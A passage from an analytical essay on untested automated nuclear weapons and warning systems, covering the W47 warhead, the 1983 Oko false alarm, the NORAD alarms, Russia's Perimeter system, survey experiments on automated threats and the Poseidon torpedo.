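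By about the start of 1961, the Navy had flown the Polaris missile itself more than 90 times, including twelve launches from submerged submarines. More flights would have done little to reveal the problem, because it was inside the warhead and developed as the warheads aged. An autonomous weapon could likewise fly well in dozens of tests that don't show how its sensors or electronics will behave after years in storage.

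Weapon scientists disagreed about whether more tests before deployment would have prevented such problems. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, another Livermore paper from the 1980s, argues that the W47 and two other warheads were not adequately tested before they entered the stockpile, and that a weapon thoroughly tested at the start does not need further nuclear explosions to maintain confidence in it. Miller and colleagues reply that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because a typical design goes through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few for meaningful statistics and far too few to cover every temperature, age and form of attack.

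Their best example is the W80, a later warhead for cruise missiles. It had passed earlier nuclear tests, as well as non-nuclear tests at low temperature. But in a nuclear test at low temperature just before deployment, its primary produced only a small fraction of the expected yield, too little to set off the second stage. The designers changed the warhead and retested it successfully, but by 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in a calculation from basic physics.

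Miller and colleagues' laboratory carried out nuclear tests, and they were arguing against further limits on testing, so their conclusions deserve some caution. They say that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with problems, and that testing revealed the problem in three quarters of these cases. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, disputes this and says that a nuclear test revealed a problem in a stockpiled weapon only once. He also says that two thirds of the problems were design errors, all of which engineers found and resolved within four years of first production.

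The W47's safing fault partly supports each side. Engineers found it by inspecting samples, as Fetter would expect, but they used a nuclear test to certify the replacement. The inspection is more relevant to autonomous weapons, because the designers had good reasons for their confidence when the warhead entered service, and only continued checks showed that they were wrong.

### Whether the defects weakened deterrence

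Fetter distinguishes a weapon's reliability from people's confidence in it, and argues that deterrence depends mostly on confidence. If leaders on each side believe that the other's weapons work, they are deterred even if the weapons would fail. The difference would become apparent only if deterrence broke down.

The W47 fits this argument well. Its fault was in a mechanism inside a sealed warhead on a submarine, and there seems to be no public evidence that Soviet leaders knew about it. If they did not, the fault gave them no reason to fear Polaris less. Snark's defects were public. Florida newspapers made fun of its crashes, and Kennedy told Congress about its low reliability in a public budget message. Soviet planners could have ignored the missile, but they would still have faced the rest of the American arsenal.

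In both cases, the United States had other forces that could retaliate. Atlas missiles and bombers could carry out Snark's mission. The American stockpile contained 24 weapon designs in 1961, so a fault in the W47 did not affect the weapons on bombers and land-based missiles. Miller and colleagues report that four of the 24 designs had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. But the problems differed from one design to another and were unlikely to prevent retaliation with every design at once.

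The Polaris force alone might still have been a serious threat to cities. Suppose, for illustration, that each warhead independently had a three in four chance of being a dud. The chance that at least one of a submarine's sixteen warheads worked would still be about 99%, or somewhat less if warheads of the same age corroded together. Such a force would be poorly suited to destroying a particular target, because the crew could not tell which warheads would explode.

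Doubt about a weapon can lead its owner to use it less, rather than raise alert levels or act early. During the moratorium, scientists reviewing earlier data realised that the B28 hydrogen bomb might not be one-point safe. Miller and colleagues report that the United States drastically slowed the bomb's production and delivery, and that Strategic Air Command missions in Europe stopped "at a time of high international tension". The bomb was in effect grounded until the scientists could move production to a safer design. However, the concern was that the bomb might explode by accident, not that it would fail, and the country had other weapons in the meantime.

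Some supporters of a test ban have argued that crises would be more stable if leaders were less sure that their weapons worked, because a first strike would look less attractive to them. Fetter allows that this argument may be sound in theory but considers it politically unwise, because leaders are unlikely to accept that they are better off doubting their own weapons. The argument is also weaker for a small arsenal, where the same doubt makes retaliation look uncertain.

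No public evidence shows that any of these defects affected the outcome of a crisis. Snark was on alert for only about fifteen months, and the Air Force retired it before East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. Polaris submarines were in service during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but Miller and colleagues give no dates for the corrosion, so it may not yet have been widespread. The period in which a hidden fault could have affected a severe crisis was therefore short, and it may not have included such a crisis.

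Even if it did include one, the fact that deterrence held would be weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Suppose someone thinks such a defect is equally likely to be harmless or to add a 10% chance of nuclear war to every severe crisis. After one severe crisis without a war, they should lower the probability that the defect is dangerous only from 50% to about 47%. It would take 21 severe crises without a war to bring it below 10%. The American record of the 1960s contains far fewer, and in most of it the rival either did not know about the fault or had plenty of other American weapons to fear.

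## The Soviet warning satellites and the false alarm of 1983

The American weapons of the 1960s mostly failed by not working, but on 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's first missile-warning satellites signalled an American attack that was not happening. The system, called Oko ("eye"), carried no weapons, but it is a well-documented analogy for untested autonomous weapons because the Soviet Union relied on automation in its nuclear forces before anyone knew how often the automation would be wrong.

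### How Oko detected a launch

Each Oko satellite used a telescope and an infrared sensor to detect the intense infrared light from a burning rocket motor. The main difficulty was sunlight, because clouds and the ground also reflect infrared. Soviet designers chose an orbit intended to avoid these reflections. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that each satellite followed a long, narrow path between about 600 km and about 39,700 km above the Earth. Near the top, over northern Europe, it viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. A missile that had climbed high enough would appear against black space.

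The designers probably also used a filter. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) believe the sensors picked up only a narrow band of infrared, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the water vapour and carbon dioxide in missile exhaust shine brightly. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at these wavelengths, and the shallow angle made the light pass through more of the atmosphere. The atmosphere also hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 km, which delayed detection by up to about a minute.

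Each satellite had this view for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The full plan had nine, partly so that several could watch the same fields at once. According to Podvig, this made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would blind them all. The designers therefore knew that reflections could keep a satellite from detecting a real launch, but in 1983 the system reported launches that had not occurred.

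### What was known when it entered service

The satellites were unreliable from the start. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before the designers removed them in 1983. The military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, although it never had more than two working satellites at a time that year. Podvig suspects that only the ground control centre began operating then. The military fully accepted the system in 1982, after new launches had raised the number of working satellites to seven. The programme had software problems before and after 1982.

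The public histories don't quote an official reason for accepting the system. The timing suggests that coverage was an important criterion, since seven satellites could watch the missile fields continuously. The military also had a strong motive to hurry, because ground radars gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack and satellites could extend this to about 30. Forden and colleagues write that the hardware had been "rushed into service". Continuous coverage meant that the satellites could see a launch, but it did not show how often the software would mistake something else for one.

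Engineers had little real data to answer that question. Until early 1981 the satellites' orbits lay too far west for them to see launches from the operational missile fields. Podvig thinks they were most likely watching American test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. A few test launches from one coastal base differ greatly from hundreds of missiles rising from the Great Plains. Nobody had ever carried out a mass missile attack, so engineers had to rely on simulation.

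Soviet engineers also needed to know what the missile fields looked like in every season and kind of weather when no missiles were being launched. Only long observation could provide this, and by September 1983 the satellites had been watching the fields for about two and a half years. Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, notes that false alarms have been more common early in the operation of a new warning system. In 2000, Forden and colleagues called Russia's accumulated records of natural phenomena an "enviable database". Soviet engineers had gathered much of it after the system became part of nuclear command.

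### The night of 26 September

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow that received the satellites' images. Relations with the United States were very poor. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

A satellite called Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit when a siren sounded and a red screen flashed a launch warning. The computer showed one missile at first, and eventually five. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov later said the computer gave the alarm its "highest" level of confidence. About 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post, according to Sun Journal, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

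The computer's rating indicated that the signal closely matched the software's criteria for a missile. The computer was analyzing light that the satellite had already collected, so its rating did not independently confirm the satellite's warning. Petrov could not yet get that confirmation from the ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps a quarter of an hour after the satellites did. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that the radars still showed nothing minutes later, but so early in the alarm this would have been only weak evidence that no missiles were coming.

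He also doubted the alarm because he expected an American attack to be massive, and five missiles made no sense as an opening strike. He distrusted the new system too, which he knew well because he had helped design and install the centre, according to a *Time* article in the AI Incident Database. Even so, he was uncertain, and later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

A hypothetical example shows why even an alarm reported with high confidence deserves doubt. If a warning system produces a serious false alarm once every ten years on average, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, then about 99% of its serious alarms will be false, even if it never misses an attack. Odds of 50/50 would be right only if a real attack were as likely as a false alarm. The calculation depends on the system's false alarm rate, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate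 for a new system.

Forden and colleagues later reconstructed the probable cause. At the moment of the alarm, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. High clouds above the base could have acted as mirrors, sending far more sunlight into the sensor than clouds normally scatter. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted new launches. They call this a guess, but it is consistent with Podvig's report that officials blamed software that could not handle reflected sunlight.

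It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted the false alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first time the sun, clouds and satellite had aligned in this way since the system became operational. However, Cosmos 1382 had been in orbit since June 1982 and had already passed through one September, when the sun is in a similar position. Either the satellite had not encountered this exact combination of sun and cloud before, or nobody had recognised that it could cause a false alarm. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping another satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, which let operators view the missile fields from a second direction.

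### How close the alarm came to a launch

Podvig writes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov's contribution was to call his superiors and insist that it was false. He disputes the popular version, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm to himself. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* states that Petrov decided not to report the alarm, and The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* states that his silence "averted a panicked retaliation".

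At least three levels of command stood above Stanislav Petrov, ending with the General Staff. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed. At most, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate. It would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything.

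This account is more convincing than the popular version because it describes how an order would have had to pass through the Soviet command, but it is open to dispute. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), Podvig himself had called launch on warning an important part of both countries' deterrence policies, and Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the launch arrangements of 1983 were unclear. Podvig also accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. A preliminary command could itself have been dangerous if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire.

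### Two American alarms caused by tests and a chip

The United States had more experience with warning satellites, but it also had serious false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders ruled out retaliation after six minutes because the satellites had not confirmed any launch.

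The attack was a simulation. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded an exercise tape into a working computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command. The National Security Archive describes the apparent cause more broadly, as routine testing of an overworked computer system. According to UPI (2019), NORAD's commander later said the precise failure could not be reproduced. In either version, test data reached screens that officers used to detect real attacks. This hazard is hard to avoid because engineers and crews lack real attack data and must practise on simulated attacks, which look real if they are done well. After the incident, NORAD kept training tapes off the main system.

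At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig reconstructs these events from declassified documents. The cause was a failed computer chip that cost 47 cents. NORAD continuously sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked, and the chip inserted the digit 2 into that number at random.

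NORAD soon declared that its sensors had detected nothing, but false numbers kept appearing at different centres and the alarm lasted more than half an hour. At 2:49 the duty officer in the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, although according to one official account all the command posts already thought the data were false. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later.

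NORAD then returned its computers to the configuration of 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. On 6 June the false numbers came back, perhaps because of this effort, and bomber crews started their engines again. The circuit check had introduced a new way for the system to fail. After the second alarm NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and it later changed the format of the message. The chip does not fully explain the false numbers, because some screens had shown numbers without a 2, such as 9,000 and 6.

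### Which safeguards an uncrewed weapon would have

In 1983 the first safeguard was Petrov, who thought about what an American attack would look like. Programmers could give a machine the same rule, to ignore attacks with only a few missiles. But that rule would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and in 1983 if the clouds had produced hundreds of reflections. Petrov could weigh several things at once, including how new the system was and what he knew about how it was built. An autonomous weapon would have no officer to do this in a situation its programming didn't cover.

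Human presence alone was a weaker safeguard than the Petrov story suggests. In June 1980, officers had direct satellite and radar data showing no attack, but the procedures kept moving towards higher alert. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more.

Independent sensors stopped the 1979 alarm and helped expose the errors of 1980. In a paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Geoffrey Forden counts four false alerts over about twenty years and finds that satellites reassured leaders in three of them. One was in January 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Western analysts believe that the Oko satellites, by then much improved, helped show that no American land-based missiles were in flight.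 An uncrewed weapon could carry two kinds of sensor and compare their readings, but a torpedo deep in the ocean could not check those readings against a national network of satellites and radars.

The analogy works best for a weapon that must recognise something for itself, such as an enemy ship or the start of a war. It applies much less to a torpedo that only navigates to a harbour its owner chose. Warning systems also run continuously for years, which creates many chances for false alarms but also for engineers to find and correct faults. A nuclear weapon that stayed in storage until a war would have no such record, so its first serious error might come when it was already armed and on its way.

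In all three alarms, commanders also had time to cancel what they had started. Time reports that Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, assured President Carter in a 1980 memo that nobody would take an "irretrievable" action on ambiguous computer data. A bomber's engines are easy to shut down after they have been started, and the same would be true of an uncrewed bomber on a runway. Once the uncrewed bomber was on patrol, recalling it would depend on its radio link and software. Commanders could not cancel an attack after launching a missile or torpedo that accepts no further orders.

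## Perimeter and the case for automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built Oko to warn its leaders before American missiles landed, and Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if the missiles had already killed them. Hruby and Miller call Perimeter the only known system for automated retaliatory launch. As with an untested autonomous weapon, its owner and its rivals must decide how far to rely on a machine that nobody has seen operate in a nuclear war.

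### What Perimeter is meant to do

Both superpowers feared "decapitation", an attack that would kill their leaders or cut them off from their forces before they could order retaliation. According to Blair (2014), American presidents responded by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders rejected this because it conflicted with a political culture of centralised control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and automated their retaliation.

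Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, gave a detailed early account of Perimeter in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). He interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. In his account, the General Staff activates Perimeter by sending part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station near Moscow. Barrett adds in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that commanders would normally leave the system off and switch it on in a crisis.

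Once active, Perimeter uses sensors to look for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion, and checks whether the links to the national leadership still work. According to Depp and Scharre's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), if the sensors register an explosion and the links have failed, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If no signal comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

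Command rockets as far as 600 miles away then receive the launch order from a buried antenna. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order and the unlock codes by radio. Blair writes that the nuclear missiles would then launch without any action by their own crews.

### How much of this is documented

Most of this description depends on what former insiders have told researchers, but US intelligence observed one test. On 13 November 1984, it tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, and the flights seemed unremarkable. Blair's sources later explained that the General Staff had activated the radio station from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the station had sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

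This was a realistic trial of how an order would reach the missiles. Blair describes no trial of how Perimeter recognises an attack, and one would have been hard to arrange. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so engineers in the 1980s could not expose the air-pressure sensors to a real nuclear blast above ground. They would have had to use old records, conventional explosives or simulations. The known test therefore supports the claim that Perimeter would launch when it should, but gives almost no evidence that it would not launch by mistake.

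Sources differ slightly on when Perimeter entered service. West Hawaii Today (2012) gives 1985 in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, whom the Soviet military assigned to perfect the system, which the newspaper calls "troubled" and "partially automatic". Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, from a university history journal, also gives 1985, while Hruby and Miller give 1986.

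The disagreement over how automatic Perimeter is matters more. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest is "totally automated". Barrett writes that a human operator in the bunker makes the final decision, and Beudot puts three duty officers there. These accounts may describe the same few people and differ only over whether their job is to decide or to follow a procedure. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the answer depends on the officers' orders and training as much as on the equipment.

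Western analysts also disagree about how much of Perimeter the Soviet Union deployed. Barrett cites a 1995 book by Blair for the view that it was only partly deployed, but Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept it on constant combat alert. Depp and Scharre report that senior Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that Russia had "improved" it. Officials have an interest in making a deterrent sound reliable, so these statements are weak evidence of how well it works. Hruby and Miller write that Perimeter is now described as a backup to Kazbek, the main Russian command system, and that unconfirmed media reports claim it uses some AI. If Russia has replaced the original software, the 1984 test is poor evidence about the present system.

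### Why it might make a crisis safer

A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles, and expects to die if it is real, has only minutes to decide whether to launch. Launching at once could start a nuclear war over a false alarm, but waiting could leave nobody to retaliate. With Perimeter, the leader can activate the system and wait, because retaliation will follow if and only if the attack is real. Depp and Scharre consider the system dangerous, but say its designers wanted to spare Soviet leaders a hasty decision.

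Perimeter also differs from a launch-on-warning policy in requiring signs of a nuclear explosion on the country's own territory. Sunlight on a satellite's sensor, which misled the computer on Petrov's shift in 1983, could not produce those signs. Barrett notes that at least one school of thought in the West considers Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning for reasons like this.

It is unclear whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. Blair writes that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning as well, though Podvig disputes that it planned to launch before explosions had occurred. If Blair is right, Perimeter added a second way for a nuclear war to start without removing the first. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders were already prepared to wait, and Perimeter may have helped them do it. Either way, the argument works only if leaders trust the system, because a leader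 who doubted that the command rockets would fly would still feel pressure to launch early.

### How it could launch by mistake

Barrett analyses the danger with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that would have to combine to cause it. For Perimeter to start a war by mistake, Russia would need to have a working system and switch it on in a crisis, the system would have to register false signs of an attack, and the operator would have to let the launch go ahead. The false signs would have to include an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time.

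A meteorite could produce the apparent explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20,000 tons. In October 1990, American satellites detected such an explosion over the Pacific and at first registered it as a possible nuclear event. The Department of Defense took several months to identify it.

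But Moscow is a small target. If the eight explosions were spread evenly over the globe, one would occur within 100 km of the city about once in 2,000 years. Perimeter would also have to be switched on at the time, and communications would have to fail. A meteorite is therefore very unlikely to cause a war, but it shows that natural events can produce signals like those the sensors are meant to detect.

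Communications are more likely to fail. Barrett suggests that heavy traffic and cyberattacks could disrupt the bunker's links during a crisis. Perimeter's network is separate from the internet, but someone could infect it with malware from a removable drive, as happened to classified American military computers in 2008. But a communications failure alone would not meet the system's conditions, because the sensors must also register an explosion.

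The two conditions give much less protection if one event can cause both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow during a crisis is one in 10,000, and that the chance of the links failing at the same moment by coincidence is one in 1,000. The chance of both is then one in ten million. If the explosion has a 50% chance of cutting the links, that chance rises to one in 20,000, 500 times higher.

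Barrett's main scenario has a common cause of this kind. During a crisis between Russia and NATO, terrorists explode a nuclear bomb near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later. The Moscow bomb triggers Perimeter's sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, but not all of its links to the missiles. The officer in the bunker feels the blast and sees that the system has recorded an attack, but doesn't know about the bomb near Washington, which would suggest that the United States was not responsible. The officer has an hour to decide whether to launch and can't get any more information. An attack by a third country such as China could look similar, since it might well strike communications and other targets together.

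Unlike the crews in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, this officer would have no other sensors to check and no superiors to ask, because Perimeter passes authority down only when contact with headquarters seems to be lost. The waiting period helps only if headquarters has survived and can restore a link before the period ends.

### Deterrence by a secret system

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but tells no one, so the machine cannot deter an attack. The same objection applies to Perimeter, which had been in service for seven or eight years when Blair described it in an American newspaper. An American leader who did not know about Perimeter could not have been deterred by it, and might have thought that a strike on the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

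Barrett answers that the system's most important audience may have been Soviet generals. If Perimeter made them confident of retaliation, they would be more willing to forgo a pre-emptive attack or a launch on warning, whether or not the Americans knew about it. This is plausible, but a deterrent is also meant to make the adversary cautious. By keeping Perimeter secret, the Soviet Union gave up whatever additional caution it might have caused in Washington, and it could have announced that the system existed without revealing its codes or locations.

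### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American military educators, argued that the United States may need an automated system of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, summarise their concern that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond to a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to keep up with these weapons.

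Perimeter gives leaders more time because it waits for explosions. The proposed system, if it had to outpace an incoming attack, might have to act on warning alone, which would expose it to false alarms like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983. It would then have Perimeter's risks without the main benefit that Perimeter's defenders claim.

Critics cited by Hruby and Miller object that operators would trust the system too readily and that training it on simulated attacks could introduce unknown faults. Hruby and Miller see little reason to fight a nuclear war at machine speed when the weapons are meant to prevent one. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz add that machine learning would make such a system more opaque than Perimeter, which follows fixed rules.

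Depp and Scharre recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike rather than "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm". This meets only part of Lowther and McGiffin's concern, because missiles on surviving submarines are of little use if nobody is left who can order their launch. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, has proposed a plan that addresses this problem more directly. As Hruby and Miller describe it, while missiles seemed to be in flight, the president would decide what the forces should do if nuclear explosions followed and the president died. The forces would retaliate only after confirming several explosions and waiting some hours. This would keep the benefit of waiting and leave the decision to a person, though officers would still have to confirm the explosions in the middle of a war.

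American policy already seems to rule out an automated retaliation system. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre want the government to reject dead-hand systems explicitly. In April 2023, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to deny funds to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control".

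### Experiments on automated threats

Perimeter is supposed to guarantee retaliation after an attack. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz have studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state threatens nuclear attack to get its way. Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate. Schelling compared these contests to a game of chicken, which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Giving the launch decision to a computer might have a similar effect, because the leader could no longer easily back down.

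Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, with preregistered hypotheses. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All respondents first read that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so.

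In the non-automated version of this threat, people controlled the launch. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that Russia had switched the system on.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. Those given the automated version read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording from the second experiment, in February 2024, to make the test harder. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of parliament, each of whom read both versions in random order. The table shows the difference between responses to the automated and non-automated threats.

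| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

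In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. But making the threat explicit also had a large effect, with or without automation. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit nuclear threat.

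The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet they were more willing to back down when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate for a new technology, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", and many respondents did not change their views.

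The threats included no information about whether Russia had tested the launch system or how often its sensors gave false alarms, so respondents had to estimate the risk of an accident from their own assumptions. The members of parliament put the risk at about 26% without automation and 28% with it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have expected a state to test such a system properly before using it. The experiments compare automated control with human control, but do not show how people would react to a system they knew was untested.

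The public experiments randomly assigned the version each person read, so they give good evidence that automation itself changed the answers. They are much weaker evidence about leaders in a crisis. Respondents risk nothing by choosing to defy Russia, and they lack the advisers, allies, secret intelligence and chance to negotiate that a prime minister would have. Even members of parliament would not usually make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which politicians and other elites almost always responded in the same direction as the public, but they also note that other studies found large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions.

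The scenario also differs from the one for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter. A threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation could make it more convincing. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already much easier to believe, and an attacker would mainly doubt whether anyone would survive to carry it out.

### Whether the system must work or only be believed

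The respondents had to accept that the automated system existed. A real government would have to persuade its rival of this, and it would be unlikely to hand over the software as proof, since the rival might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that leaders dislike giving up control and have a reason to bluff, because a false claim could bring the benefits of automation without its risks. But they argue that a rival might take the claim seriously, even without being certain it was true, if a leader made it publicly, if the government was losing a war, or if an autocrat was known to distrust the army.

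Invented numbers can illustrate what testing adds. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that an automated retaliation system exists, and a 60% chance that it would work if it exists. The attacker would then see a 30% chance that the system would retaliate after a decapitation strike, which could be enough to deter the strike. Tests could raise the second estimate to 95%, and the overall chance to about 48%, but only if the attacker learned of the results. Convincing the attacker that the system exists would raise the overall chance to 60% without further tests.

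Whether an automated retaliation system deters a rival depends mainly on whether the rival believes it works. North Korea, which has written automatic retaliation into law, may gain some deterrence whether or not it has a working system. Doubts about reliability could even help a government that wants to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. But the same fear could provoke a first strike.

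Even if a rival believes a bluff about automated retaliation, the leaders who are bluffing know they have no such system to fall back on, so they remain under pressure to launch on warning. To wait safely, they need a real system and good evidence that it will launch after an attack and at no other time. A government that wants only to frighten its rival would be safer with a convincing bluff than with a real but untested system. The untested system would add the risk of a mistaken launch without making the threat more credible to a rival that could not inspect it.

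## Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo

Perimeter would trigger retaliation after an attack, and Poseidon would deliver it, perhaps days later. Poseidon is a very large torpedo powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. Russia intends it to leave a submarine, cross an ocean without a crew and explode off an enemy coast. It fits the claim about untested autonomous weapons better than any of the American weapons of the 1960s. But Russia had not put it into service by late 2026, so analysts can still only reason about its effect on a crisis.

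According to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, the idea for Poseidon goes back to the 1950s, when a giant torpedo seemed a possible alternative to missiles for carrying heavy warheads. The Rubin design bureau in St Petersburg began preliminary work around the end of the Soviet period. In 2015 Russian television showed a slide about the project, then called Status-6. The stated purpose was to destroy important economic sites on an enemy's coast and to contaminate wide areas, making them unusable for a long time.

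### Claims, estimates and observations

Many of the published figures come from Russian officials and state media, and the rest are mostly outside estimates. *2M39 Posejdon*, an article on the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, repeats the speed and depth claimed by the Russian state news agency TASS. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres and a range of 10,000 km. Nilsen writes for the Barents Observer, a Norwegian newspaper that first reported on the weapon in 2016.

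| Feature | Published figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Ran for an unstated time in October 2025 | Claimed by Putin |
| Size | About 2 m across and 20 to 25 m long | Estimated |
| Mass | Up to 100 tonnes | Estimated |
| Speed | 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 km/h) | Claimed by TASS |
| Depth | More than 1,000 m | Claimed by TASS |
| Range | 10,000 km, or practically unlimited | Estimated |
| Yield | From less than 2 to 100 megatons | Estimated |
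| Carriers | The submarines Belgorod and Khabarovsk | Observed |
| Torpedoes carried | Four or six on Belgorod, six on Khabarovsk | Estimated |

Some sources give very different figures for speed and depth. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* reports a possible speed of 100 knots, and the Polish publisher Altair cites unofficial data that give a depth of only 200 metres. The reported size and mass are also hard to reconcile. A cylinder 2 metres across and 25 metres long displaces about 80 tonnes of seawater, so a 100-tonne torpedo of that size would sink whenever it stopped.

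Estimates of Poseidon's yield vary too widely to be useful. Portal Obronny gives two megatons and adds that some sources put it much lower. Gazzetta's *Το υποβρύχιο-εφιάλτης της Ρωσίας*, a Greek report, gives a range of two to ten megatons and mentions claims of 100, twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. Putin said only that Poseidon's power significantly exceeds that of Sarmat, Russia's new heavy missile, according to TRT World (2025). Even a two-megaton explosion would destroy a port, but some Russian commentators say Poseidon would also cause a radioactive tsunami. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026), from an independent Russian news outlet, reports that calculations and modelling rule out a catastrophic wave of this kind.

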